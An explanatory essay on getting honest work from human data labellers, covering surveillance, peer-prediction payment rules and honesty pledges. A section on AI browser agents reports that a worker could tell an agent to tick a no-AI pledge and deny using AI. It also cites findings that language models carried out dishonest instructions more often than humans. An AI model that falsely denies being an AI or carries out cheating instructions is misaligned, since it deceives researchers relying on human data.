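Audits also come late, and Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues (2026) argue in *RE-AD* that by the time an auditor finds a misunderstanding, workers may have to redo much of the job. They built a system at Uber AI Solutions that gives feedback while people work. An AI model first breaks the project's guidelines into separate rules. Ordinary code then checks rules about format, such as word counts, and AI models check the rest, including tone. The worker typically sees any suggestion within about two seconds and can ignore it.

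During a month of real use, workers accepted and fixed 82 percent of the errors the system flagged. The study had no comparison group, and Malreddy and colleagues acknowledge that workers may have been learning anyway and that the interface changed during the same period. The figure also leaves out any errors the system did not flag.

In tests on artificial conversations, the system was perfect on format, but only 40 percent of its warnings about subjective rules were correct. If it was equally unreliable in real use, either most of its warnings there concerned simpler rules or workers accepted some bad advice. A company that wants independent human judgment should be wary of an AI model that nudges people towards the tone it classifies as professional.

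Live feedback mainly prevents honest mistakes, and perhaps some low effort. It has no obvious effect on fabrication, since an invented conversation can meet every guideline.

### Wrongful rejection and surveillance

Every check rejects some honest people. In the ten-question test, 7 percent of careful workers fail. If a company tests 900 careful workers and 100 guessers, it rejects about 63 careful workers and 95 guessers. About four in ten of the people it rejects are therefore careful workers.

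The risk is higher when the evidence is a matter of opinion. Among the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use, the most common signs were fast work and features of the writing, such as a style that sounded like AI. Thirty-nine percent had rejected submissions, and the same share had blocked workers. Velutharambath and colleagues consider such signs unreliable and warn that researchers may be punishing honest people and throwing away good data. WULab's *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys*, a guide for university researchers, recommends combining several indicators and having a person review every automatic flag.

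Workers often can't find out what they did wrong. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker on the platform Outlier describes earning $20 to $30 comparing AI answers, then losing access to their account over an alleged policy breach and receiving no pay or proper explanation. This is only the worker's side, but it shows why a company that punishes people based on a check also needs an appeals process.

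Close monitoring also intrudes on workers' privacy. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in four European countries over its treatment of Outlier workers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the complaints describe up to 19 trackers that record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. A research group found that the data could be turned into a video of the whole work session. Workers also had to submit identity documents and videos of their faces.

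Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that workers agree to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing as of early November, when *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reported on the dispute.

A company's records can also leak. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, has confirmed that a cyberattack in March 2026 exposed sensitive personal data, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Lawyers suing the company allege in Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* that it held recorded interviews, facial data, background checks and screenshots of workers' own devices. A labelling company can reduce this risk by recording only what it needs. For instance, WULab recommends logging whether someone typed or pasted, without storing anything sensitive.

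### Being watched while using AI

Observation can change how people work even when they are doing nothing wrong. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, used the freelance platform Upwork to hire 450 people with data annotation experience. They sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and truck. After each choice, they saw an AI model's recommendation and could switch to it if it differed from theirs. The workers knew the model was right 85 percent of the time.

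Each worker earned $10, and 30 percent would get a second job at double the pay, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while the rest knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the specialist would judge how accurate they were likely to be in the same task with the same AI help.

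| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer (all images) | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose AI use was visible followed good advice less often and became less accurate as a result. They spent about two seconds longer on their first choice but did not choose better, and they did not become more selective about which advice to follow. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their strong track record made no difference.

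Almog attributes this to workers' fear of seeming to lack confidence in their own judgment. When they could choose a compliment for their public profile, 26 percent of those who expected the profile to mention their AI use picked one about confidence in their judgment, compared with 12 percent of the private group. About 30 percent of the workers asked Almog to leave their AI use out of the profile. Their fear had some basis, because when workers later rated one another for money, they penalised three extra uses of AI advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

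AI use was permitted and helpful in this task, so observation did harm. In a task that needs purely human judgments, the same reaction would be useful but modest, since workers still accepted the AI's advice in about 56 percent of the cases where they disagreed with it. Almog's software recorded every switch, so workers couldn't hide their AI use. On an ordinary labelling job they often can, and a company that lets AI use count against them gives them a reason to hide it. If a company allows AI for some steps, it should say so and tell workers exactly who will see the records.

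### What supporters of pledges say in reply

Supporters of pledges can point out that checks are weakest where AI developers most need human judgment. Developers can't use a gold question to find out which of two sensible replies a worker honestly prefers, or a keystroke record to tell whether the worker read both to the end. They have to trust the worker to some extent, and a pledge is at least a direct way to ask for honesty.

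Pledges are also far cheaper than second labels or expert audits, and they give the company no sensitive data to lose.

Simply asking people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use it, without enforcing the request, and none showed signs of using it. Four of the 50 people who got the same survey without the request did, but a difference that small could easily be chance. WULab's guide lists more than a dozen ways to detect AI, and it also recommends reminding people that AI use is forbidden. It cites Prolific's own estimate that these reminders can reduce AI-assisted answers by more than 60 percent.

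The low cost of a pledge is a good reason to try one, but the argument that pledges help with private judgments is weaker than it looks. If nobody can check a preference, a company can't tell whether a pledge made it more sincere. The company can only test the pledge on work it can verify and hope that the effect carries over to the rest, so it needs some checks even if it believes in pledges. It could use gold questions and small audits for everyone, monitor workers more closely when their results look wrong, and add a specific pledge for the judgments it can't check. Payment rules can also help with some of those judgments, because they can reward informative answers even when nobody knows the correct one.

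## Paying workers so that honest effort earns most

Suppose a company pays 10 cents for each comment that a worker labels as toxic or harmless. Reading a comment carefully takes 30 seconds, and guessing takes five. A careful worker spends an hour on a batch of 120 comments and a guesser spends ten minutes, but both earn $12. If the careful worker's time is worth $12 an hour, the extra 50 minutes cost them $10, or about 8.3 cents per label. Workers who keep a pledge to be careful still bear that loss, which a better payment rule would remove.

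For honest effort to earn the most, a payment rule must pay careful workers more than careless ones, by at least enough to make up for the extra effort. It must also leave workers no reason to hide what they think, for instance by giving the answer they expect most people to give. Gold questions can do both when the company knows the right answer. For other questions, the company may have only other workers' answers to compare against.

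Paying workers just for agreeing with each other doesn't work. Suppose 5 percent of the comments are toxic and careful workers are right 80 percent of the time. Two careful workers agree on 68 percent of comments, because both are right on 64 percent and both are wrong on 4 percent. A worker who calls every comment harmless without reading it agrees with a careful worker 77 percent of the time.

### Truth serum and peer prediction

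Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a rule for questions that have no correct answer. Each person gives their own answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = log(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 30 percent of workers prefer reply B to reply A, but the average prediction was 20 percent. Choosing B scores log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and choosing A scores log(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. Workers also earn points for accurate predictions.

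The method relies on the tendency of people who hold an opinion to give higher estimates of how many others share it, as Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004) explains. Someone who prefers B therefore expects B to be more popular than the group predicts, even if they know they are in the minority, so they expect to score best by reporting that preference.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced peer prediction, in which workers give only their own answer. The company converts that answer into a forecast of what another worker will say and pays according to how accurate the forecast is. In the example with 5 percent toxic comments, a careful worker who thinks a comment is toxic should expect a 30 percent chance that a colleague will call it toxic, compared with 21 percent if they think it is harmless. The company pays by a proper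 scoring rule, a formula that pays most on average when the forecast matches the true probability. The worker therefore earns most on average by reporting "toxic" when they believe it, even though most colleagues would say "harmless".

Miller and colleagues proved that honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no worker can gain by switching strategies while everyone else stays honest. But there are other equilibria, such as everyone answering "harmless" without reading. Each worker's answer then implies a 21 percent chance that a colleague will say "toxic", and the colleague never does. This forecast is more accurate than honest workers' forecasts usually are, so the lazy workers earn more.

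Both methods are also hard to use for labelling. Peer prediction requires the company to know in advance how common toxic comments are and how accurate its workers are. The truth serum needs many people to answer each question, but a labelling company typically buys only a few labels per item.

### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a simpler rule for yes/no questions. It compares workers across several items:

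1. Give a worker 1 point if their answer to an item matches a colleague's answer to the same item.
2. Take one other item from each of them, two different items, and subtract 1 point if those answers match.
3. Multiply the result by a sum of money that the company chooses.

Answers to unrelated items match only by chance, so step 2 removes the agreement that workers could get without reading the items. Suppose that half of the comments are toxic and that two workers, each right 80 percent of the time, make their mistakes independently. They agree on 68 percent of shared items and 50 percent of unrelated ones, so each earns an average of 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 points per label. A worker who guesses at random matches a careful colleague half the time in both steps and earns nothing on average. Someone who always says "toxic" also earns nothing on average, even if the colleague does the same, because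 the two match every time in both steps.

More generally, the expected score is

2 × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1) × h × (1 − h),

where p and q are the two workers' accuracies and h is the share of items whose true answer is yes. (Dasgupta and Ghosh's simplified formula omits the factor of 2, but the line above it in their proof gives 0.18.)

The company can now work out the bonus. If a point is worth b cents, careful work earns 0.18b more per label than guessing and costs the worker 8.3 cents in extra time. So b must be more than 8.3/0.18, or about 46 cents. If only 5 percent of comments are toxic, the expected score falls to 0.034, and a point must be worth about $2.44.

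In both cases the company pays careful workers about 8.3 cents per label on average, but individual payments vary much more when a point is worth more. Even with balanced labels, a careful worker who labels ten comments ends up with zero points or fewer roughly a quarter of the time. With 120 comments, that happens in about one batch in 400, so the rule suits long jobs better than short ones.

Workers can't be expected to pay the company when their score is negative. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every payment, but at 46 cents a point this would be expensive, and guessers would receive the extra point too. Paying nothing for a batch with a negative total is cheaper. A guesser would then average about 3 points over 120 comments, compared with 22 for a careful worker, so the company would need to raise the value of a point slightly to compensate.

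Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest work by everyone is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays workers more. They assumed that a worker either studies the item or learns nothing about it, and that workers don't know whom the company will compare them with.

The rule needs another refinement for questions with more than two possible answers. If two people grade an essay 1 and 2 out of 5, they nearly agree, but the rule treats this as a complete mismatch. Graders could earn more by agreeing to report both grades as 1 than by grading honestly. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) checked 325,523 grades that students in online courses had given one another. The condition that rules out such tricks held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more than three.

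Their alternative, correlated agreement, counts two answers as a match if they occur together on the same item more often than on unrelated items. An answer of 1 can therefore match an answer of 2. No strategy pays more than honesty under this rule, and ignoring the items always pays less. Some inaccurate strategies can pay as much as honesty, so the rule gives workers a stronger reason to look at each item than to report exactly what they see.

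### When workers copy the same model

A worker with a chatbot can learn something about an item without studying it, which violates the assumption behind Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof. If two workers copy the same model, they always agree on the shared item. If the model labels half of all items "toxic", they agree on half of the unrelated items, so each expects 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 points, almost three times what honest effort earns.

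The workers don't need to conspire or even know of each other. If a worker's colleague is careful, the worker can copy a model that is right 80 percent of the time and expect 0.18 points, the same as an honest worker. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, the copier can expect 0.24.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that workers can coordinate on any feature that is easy to see, such as an essay's length or the number of grammatical mistakes. If everyone marks long comments as toxic, for example, they agree perfectly. The paper proves that when a company doesn't know in advance what pattern honest answers should follow, no payment rule based only on workers' reports can guarantee that honest work pays best. The reports can look the same whether workers judged the comments or just counted the words.

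Gao and colleagues recommend checking a random share of answers against those of a trusted evaluator and paying a fixed amount for the rest. Suppose the company checks one label in ten and the evaluator is always right. If a careful worker passes a check 80 percent of the time and a guesser 50 percent, a pass must be worth at least 8.3/(0.1 × 0.3) cents, or about $2.78, to make up for the 8.3 cents of extra effort a careful label takes. They also proved that adding peer prediction for the unchecked labels increases the number of checks needed under every rule of this type they considered, because the peer payments give workers a reason to stay lazy when everyone else is lazy.

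Dasgupta and Ghosh had rejected random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed. Gao and colleagues show that peer payments don't make these checks cheaper, but the checks could still be too expensive. Their method also assumes that careful work matches the trusted evaluator's judgments better than the easy substitute does, which isn't true where a chatbot is more accurate than the workers.

### Paying for what people add to the model

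*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts correlated agreement to this problem. The company first labels the items, or a sample of them, with a language model and groups them by the model's answer. When it compares workers, it takes the shared item and the unrelated items from the same group.

Among items the model labelled toxic, two workers who copy the model always say "toxic". They agree on the shared item and on unrelated ones, so their expected score is 1 − 1 = 0. Two careful workers still agree more often on the shared item than on unrelated ones, because both tend to notice when the model is wrong. If the model is right 80 percent of the time, they agree on 68 percent of shared items and about 56.5 percent of unrelated ones.

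The table compares the two rules. It assumes that half of the comments are toxic, that careful workers and the model are each right 80 percent of the time with independent errors, and that the company and the copiers get the same answers from the model.

| Pair of workers | Points per label, original rule | Points per label, within the model's piles |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One careful, one guessing | 0 | 0 |
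| One careful, one copying the model | 0.18 for each | 0 for each |
| Both copying the model | 0.50 | 0 |

The correction makes honest work more expensive to reward. A point must now be worth at least 72 cents instead of 46, and at least $1.29 if the model is right 90 percent of the time. As the model improves, people have less to add, and the company needs a larger and riskier bonus to make them try. The third row also shows that honest workers earn nothing on items where the company happens to compare them with a copier.

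In practice, the company won't have the exact answers the copiers used. Zhang and colleagues tested five language models and found that separate answers from the same model still had something in common after the correction. They had much more in common when the company and the copier used different models. But as long as the company used the copier's model, two people's answers were still more closely related than a person's and a model's. If the company doesn't know which model the copier used, Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each worker against several models and using the lowest score.

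They tested the method on real labels, replacing some of the workers with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, guessed, or usually gave the most common answer. In a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between two AI replies, a randomly chosen original worker outscored a randomly chosen cheat about 85 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent under ordinary correlated agreement and 68 percent under the Dawid–Skene method. On labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the method improved on ordinary correlated agreement by only one or two percentage points.

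This is promising for preference data, where other checks are weakest. But Zhang and colleagues tested whether the scores could identify cheats, not whether basing pay on the scores would make workers try harder. A cheat outscored an original worker about 15 percent of the time, so a company that used the scores to set pay would underpay some honest people. An honest worker whose taste closely matched the model's would also earn very little. And the guarantee doesn't cover a worker who forms a real opinion and then blends it with the model's answer.

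### Tests with real people

There is much more theory about these rules than evidence that they work on people. Gao and colleagues cite three earlier experiments in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues note that one of the successful experiments offered many possible answers, which made it harder for participants to coordinate. Yes/no labelling has only two possible answers, so workers would not face that difficulty.

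Bonuses tied to gold questions are easier to explain. Liu and colleagues used them with 90 annotators on Prolific. Each annotator judged nine pairs of AI replies, choosing the safer reply in each. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and annotators who got both right received a bonus worth half their base pay. When the gold questions were realistic, annotators who earned the bonus were right on 92.2 percent of the other pairs, compared with 81.1 percent for those who didn't. When the gold questions instead told annotators which answer to select, the figures were 90.3 and 83.3 percent.

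The bonus therefore went mostly to better annotators, but the experiment had no group without a bonus, so we can't tell whether the money improved anyone's work. The incentive was also weaker than it looks. A careful annotator who is right 92 percent of the time gets both gold questions right about 85 percent of the time, while a guesser does so 25 percent of the time. On average, the careful annotator earns about 27 percent more for the job. If careful work takes more than 27 percent longer, guessing still pays better per hour.

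### Bonus contracts for preference labels

A bonus for quality requires some way to measure it, and for preferences even an expert's opinion is a poor measure. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on models that predict which replies people prefer, reports that many pairs of replies were so ambiguous or subjective that trained annotators couldn't confidently choose the better one. If an expert disagrees with a worker about such a pair, the worker may have been careless or may have different taste.

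In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many of each worker's labels an expert would have to check to identify workers who were not fully careful. On three of four preference datasets, the expert would have to check between 100 and 500 labels per worker, even under optimistic assumptions. For someone who produces 1,000 labels a week, that could mean rechecking a few hundred every week. A company with the money for that much expert checking could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

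One proposal is to show some pairs to the same worker twice and check whether the answers match. Suppose a careful worker gives the same answer 95 percent of the time. A worker who guesses would do so 50 percent of the time, and one who is careful on 80 percent of pairs and guesses on the rest would do so 86 percent of the time. The test doesn't penalise unusual taste, because it compares each worker's answers only with their own.

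The calculation assumes that careless workers choose at random, but many shortcuts are more consistent than that. Someone who always picks the longer reply would pass perfectly, as would someone who copies a chatbot that gives the same answer each time. Swapping the order of the replies would expose people who always pick the first one, but not these two.

Once a company has a measure of quality, it can pay a fixed bonus to everyone above a threshold or make pay rise steadily with the score. A threshold has the same weakness as a gold-question test, since workers can do just enough to pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared how far each contract falls short of the result the company would get if it could observe effort directly. With n monitored labels, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for a threshold and 1/n for steadily rising pay. Going from 100 monitored labels to 1,000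 therefore reduces the shortfall about fourfold with a threshold and tenfold with rising pay.

This favours rising pay when the company monitors many labels. But these mathematical results describe how the shortfall shrinks, and they don't show which contract works better with ten monitored labels. Liu and colleagues add in their gold-question paper that a threshold gives the company clearer control over the minimum standard.

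### Disagreement, collusion and rules nobody understands

Paying workers for agreement becomes unfair when honest people differ. Suppose two workers with similar taste agree on 55 percent of shared pairs and 50 percent of unrelated ones. Each expects to earn only 0.05 points, so a point must be worth at least $1.67 to cover the cost of careful work. A worker whose community has different views might agree with colleagues on only 40 percent of shared pairs. That worker would expect −0.10 points for answering honestly and would earn more by guessing or copying the majority.

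The truth serum avoids this in theory, since the minority can score well. But it assumes that people start from the same beliefs about the population and differ only in what they infer from their own opinions. It also needs far more answers per question than a preference dataset normally has. In the dataset Zhang and colleagues used, each pair had labels from two ordinary workers and two experts. Comparing workers with others from the same community might help, but the company would need enough workers from each community and would have to ask them which one they belong to.

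Workers who already share a group chat can easily collude. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, they earn nothing by agreeing to call every comment "toxic", but they can earn 0.50 points by agreeing to say it about every comment longer than 20 words. Random matching doesn't prevent this if enough workers have joined in. Checks by someone outside the group do prevent it, so a company that uses a peer rule still needs some trusted labels.

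Workers also have to understand the rule, or at least believe that honesty pays. Shnayder and colleagues avoid asking for predictions about other people because such forms are cumbersome and people are "notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities". Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is easier to explain: "You earn more when you agree with a colleague about the same comment more often than chance would predict." But workers may hear only "agree with a colleague" and start guessing what the colleague will say.

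A company can weaken the incentive to be honest by paying a prize only to workers who reach a certain score. Most of the proofs concern average pay, and a worker who needs that score to receive anything may prefer a riskier strategy. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for rules with a stronger guarantee of truthfulness, and concentrates on simple agreement scores because the guarantee requires them.

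### Whether bonuses crowd out goodwill

Some people label carefully for flat pay because they think they should. A bonus could weaken that motive by making the job feel like a game to win, an effect economists call crowding out. Shnayder and colleagues raise a similar worry that people who would otherwise tell the truth might start to misreport because a payment rule gives them something to gain.

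Suppose a worker's sense of duty makes careful work worth 9 cents per label to them. This exceeds the 8.3-cent cost of the effort, so they work carefully without a bonus. If the company introduces a bonus that adds an average of 3 cents for careful work but reduces the value of duty to 4 cents, the total falls to 7 cents and the worker starts guessing. A small bonus may therefore be worse than none, but one that covers the full cost of effort avoids this problem.

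We don't know whether this happens among data workers. In Peer and Feldman's experiment, the threat of a fine didn't weaken the effect of an honesty pledge, which suggests that financial incentives and moral appeals can work together. But the fine was for cheating, which the pledge also ruled out, and a bonus for agreement may reward something other than honesty. The risk is probably greatest for volunteers and for experts who care about the project, since crowd workers already treat labelling mainly as paid work. A company could find out by randomly assigning workers to flat pay or bonuses, keeping average earnings the same, and comparing the two groups on labels that don't affect pay.

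## What happened when crowd workers, survey respondents and reviewers were asked to be honest

Outside the laboratory games, a few studies have tested honesty requests or promises on people supplying real data, such as crowd workers writing summaries, survey respondents, and scientists reviewing papers. These studies are more relevant to a labelling company, but they are harder to interpret because the researchers usually had to estimate who had broken the rule.

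### Asking crowd workers not to use a chatbot

The most informative of these experiments took place on Prolific in July 2023. Veselovsky and colleagues randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups of about 80 and had them all summarise a medical abstract. The groups differed in their instructions about AI and in how hard it was to use a chatbot. Some workers saw the abstract as ordinary text, some as an image, and some as text on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

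To estimate LLM use, the researchers trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and on summaries by OpenAI's models. For each new summary, the classifier estimated the probability that an LLM had written it. The average probability in each group served as the estimated share of LLM use:

| Request | Ordinary page | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting blocked |
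|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect ("in your own words") | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct (do not use ChatGPT or other AI) | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

In the headline result, estimated use fell from 27.6 to 15.9 percent among workers who got both the direct request and the image, but the request accounts for less than half of that drop. On the ordinary page, the direct request lowered estimated use by 3.6 points, and the margins of error overlap. Averaged over the three page designs, it lowered use by about six points, or roughly a quarter, while each of the two hurdles lowered it by about seven. The indirect request changed use by two points, which could easily be chance.

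The direct request also warned workers that "we will be monitoring to see if you use those tools", according to the preprint by Veselovsky and colleagues. Workers who got no request read only that the researchers would inspect some of the summaries. The direct request therefore combined a new rule, a reason to follow it and a threat, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

Workers' own accounts would have made the direct request look much more effective. After the task, the researchers asked everyone whether they had used AI, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay or account. On the ordinary page, the direct request cut admitted use by four-fifths, from 15.8 to 3.0 percent, while the classifier's estimate fell by only about an eighth. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues found the same problem with their honour code, which made cheats less willing to confess.

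Two further signs helped identify LLM users with more certainty. Some workers finished faster than anyone could plausibly read the abstract and type a summary, and some pasted text with the extra blank lines that ChatGPT's website added at the time. Only 11 of the 31 people identified this way admitted using an LLM.

The direct request also had a drawback: it lowered keyword retention by 5.8 percent. To measure retention, the researchers marked the words in each abstract that described the study's participants, treatment and results, and counted how many appeared in the summaries. Fewer chatbot summaries would explain some of the drop, since summaries that the classifier attributed to an LLM kept 40 percent of the keywords and the others kept 31 percent. But the researchers found a similar drop among summaries that seemed human. They suspect that workers who had just read a warning about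 AI became reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the summaries are for. The LLM summaries were much more alike than the human ones, which harms a dataset meant to capture how different people write. A company that only wants accurate summaries might prefer to let workers use an LLM.

A worker's declaration that they didn't use AI may not convince other people. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), 491 people in the UK could spend up to 40 pence of their own money to reduce the bonuses of others who had counted emojis with or without an AI model's help. On average, they destroyed 36 percent of the earnings of people who had relied on the model throughout. They were also harsher on people who said they had never used the model than on people whose recorded behaviour showed they hadn't.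 Workers therefore have a reason to hide AI use, and those who honestly deny it get little credit.

### Rates and trials since 2023

The 2023 estimates of how many crowd workers use LLMs are out of date, and newer ones vary too much for any single figure to replace them. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers in a Mechanical Turk experiment used LLMs to write summaries. Xu and Malkin's 2025 figures were 84 percent on Mechanical Turk and 8 percent on Prolific.

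The low Prolific figure may reflect the task rather than more honest workers, since a survey about drones gives people less reason to open a chatbot than a 100-word summary of a medical paper does. The rate also depends on how it is measured. In a pilot study on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues found that 45 percent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though some of them may have had innocent reasons. In the main study, which blocked pasting and added several bot checks, 4.7 percent tried to copy or paste. A company that wants to know whether a pledge works has to measure the rate on its own task first.

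Xu and Malkin also ran a newer trial, using a request close to a pledge. A page at the start explained that the survey needed the opinions of real people and asked participants to "agree to complete this survey without AI assistance." They found a drop from four suspected AI users in 50 to none. That drop looks even less certain because another group of 50 on Prolific, who got a longer survey and no request, included only one suspected user. A trial would need about 550 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 8 to 4 percent.

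On Mechanical Turk, researchers blocked copying and pasting instead of asking workers not to use an LLM. They estimate that at least 28 percent of participants still used one. Useless answers replaced some of the AI use, with 29 percent of participants giving responses such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. The block did not make these workers put in more effort. A pledge that mentions only AI could have the same result, so pledges should also describe what careful work involves.

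Who workers expect to read their work may matter more than how a request for honesty is worded. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) reports an experiment on Prolific in which workers used ChatGPT less when a person assessed their work than when an AI system did. They may have respected a human reader more or been more afraid of getting caught. Either way, a company whose staff read the work could tell workers so at no extra cost.

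### When an AI agent reads the pledge

In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested what happens when only an AI agent operating the browser reads a request. They ran each of three such agents on their survey 30 times without the request and 30 times with it.

| Agent | Completed the ordinary survey | Completed the survey with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Perplexity | 21 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
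| Gemini | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The request had a much clearer effect on the agents than on people. Gemini declined even the ordinary survey because the consent form indicated that the researchers wanted human answers. Perplexity completed seven surveys that included the request, and in each it chose the option saying it could not guarantee that it would avoid AI. When asked about AI use, the agents disclosed it in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed across all versions, while every Prolific participant denied it.

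A clear rule on the first page may prevent some careless use of AI agents, even if the worker never reads it. Relying on this would be risky. Xu and Malkin gave the agents short, simple prompts, and a determined worker could tell an agent to tick the box and deny using AI, or choose a more obedient agent. Agents are also changing quickly.

Delegation could also weaken a pledge by letting people cheat without telling a lie themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a set of experiments published in *Nature* in 2025. In one task, about 95 percent of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. When people instead set a goal for an AI system, on a scale from accuracy to profit, only 12 to 16 percent were honest. They could cheat by asking for profit, without telling the system to lie.

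This fits the theory of self-concept maintenance, since a vague instruction lets people cheat and still think well of themselves. A data worker who has promised to label honestly might tell a chatbot to "finish this batch quickly" without feeling that they had broken the promise. The experiments tested delegation rather than pledges, so this is an inference, but it is a reason to word pledges so that they cover workers' tools as well as their answers.

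In the same experiments, language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. Adding a rule against the specific form of cheating to the prompt reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

### Promising to answer carefully

In the 1970s and 1980s, the survey researcher Charles Cannell and his colleagues had interviewers ask respondents to commit to answering carefully. Katz, Virgile and colleagues (2021), in *Can you commit to this survey?*, quote their definition of the technique: "an overt agreement to work hard to provide complete and accurate information". The technique mainly targets satisficing, which Clifford and Jerit (2015), following Jon Krosnick, describe as doing just enough to satisfy the request. Labellers who skim the last part of a batch are doing much the same.

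Later researchers, including Frederick Conrad, moved the idea from face-to-face interviews to web surveys. *Respondent commitment* describes a German online survey about employment that asked people to commit to giving complete, accurate and honest answers. The study then compared some answers with administrative records, which is a far better test of accuracy than how long people spent on a page.

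The study found several promising effects, particularly when it compared people who committed with people who declined. But participants chose whether to commit, and those who agree to be careful are probably more careful to begin with, so the two groups would differ even if the promise had no effect. To measure the effect of asking, researchers have to compare everyone they asked, including those who declined, with the people they didn't ask.

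Katz and colleagues compared people who saw a commitment request with people who did not, in a US Census Bureau survey on mortgages and wildfires. All 75 people who saw the request agreed to it, but their answers were not clearly better than those of the 83 who did not see it. For example, 39 percent of them gave a usable explanation of private mortgage insurance, compared with 58 percent of the others. More of those who saw the request said they had consulted records such as loan statements (13 of 50, compared with 7 of 55), which could make answers more accurate. The survey was too small to support a conclusion either way.

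In *Evaluating methods to prevent and detect inattentive respondents in web surveys*, Olbrich, Sakshaug and Lewandowski asked people at the start of a survey to commit to high-quality answers. Olbrich reports in a summary of the experiment that this had no effect on several indicators of inattention.

The most favorable result comes from Qualtrics, a company that sells survey software. *Improve data quality by using a commitment request instead of attention checks* (2022) describes its trial with about 4,000 people in five groups. One group had to say whether they would give thoughtful answers, three got a type of attention check, and the fifth got neither. Qualtrics then looked for 11 other signs of poor quality, such as inconsistent answers, and counted the people who showed at least two.

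Qualtrics reports that 4.6 percent of the commitment group had such problems, compared with 11.0 percent of the group that got nothing. But the first figure leaves out 34 people who failed the commitment request, and 44 percent of them had quality problems. The last column puts those who failed each check back into their group:

| Group | Quality problems among people who passed | Quality problems among everyone |
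|---|---|---|
| No request or check | – | 11.0% |
| Commitment request | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| "Which of these is a vegetable?" | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| Type the word "purple" | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| Warning to people who answered too fast | 9.7% | 10.3% |

The commitment request still does better than no request, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But its advantage over the vegetable question shrinks to about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The trial therefore gives little support to its title's advice to replace attention checks with a promise. An easy question may remind people to pay attention just as well. Qualtrics also reports results for only about 85 percent of the people it assigned to these groups and doesn't explain what happened to the rest.

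Some of the results may conflict because people don't always take in the message. Vésteinsdóttir, Joinson and colleagues (2018) report in *Questions on honest responding* that more than a quarter of participants in internet surveys don't read the instructions, so the researchers moved the appeal for honesty from the introduction into the questions themselves.

*The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding* (Brühlmann, Memeti and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of forcing people to read a warning. 812 Mechanical Turk workers took a 300-item personality questionnaire, a task about as monotonous as many labelling jobs. One group saw a warning that careless workers would not be paid. A second group had to type out the same warning, which was shown as an image so that they couldn't copy and paste it. A third group saw no warning.

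Showing people the warning had no effect, but having them type it out improved five of the nine measures of care, including how consistently they answered similar questions. Significantly more people in the typing group quit, however, so some of the improvement may have come from careless workers leaving rather than from anyone becoming more careful. That may be just as good for a company, as long as it can find replacements and the workers who leave are not mostly honest people who type slowly or have poor English.

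The text people typed was a threat, so the result doesn't show that typing a promise would work. It does suggest that putting a message in an unread line on a welcome page is a poor way to test it.

### Promising not to look up the answers

The strongest survey evidence for a promise concerns online political knowledge quizzes, where people can search for the answers. Volunteers who provide a human baseline for an AI test can similarly consult a chatbot. *Cheating on Political Knowledge Questions in Online Surveys* (Clifford and Jerit, 2016) compared three ways of discouraging such searches among 845 students who took an eight-question quiz.

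| Instructions | Admitted getting help | Average number correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary introduction | 41% | 5.1 |
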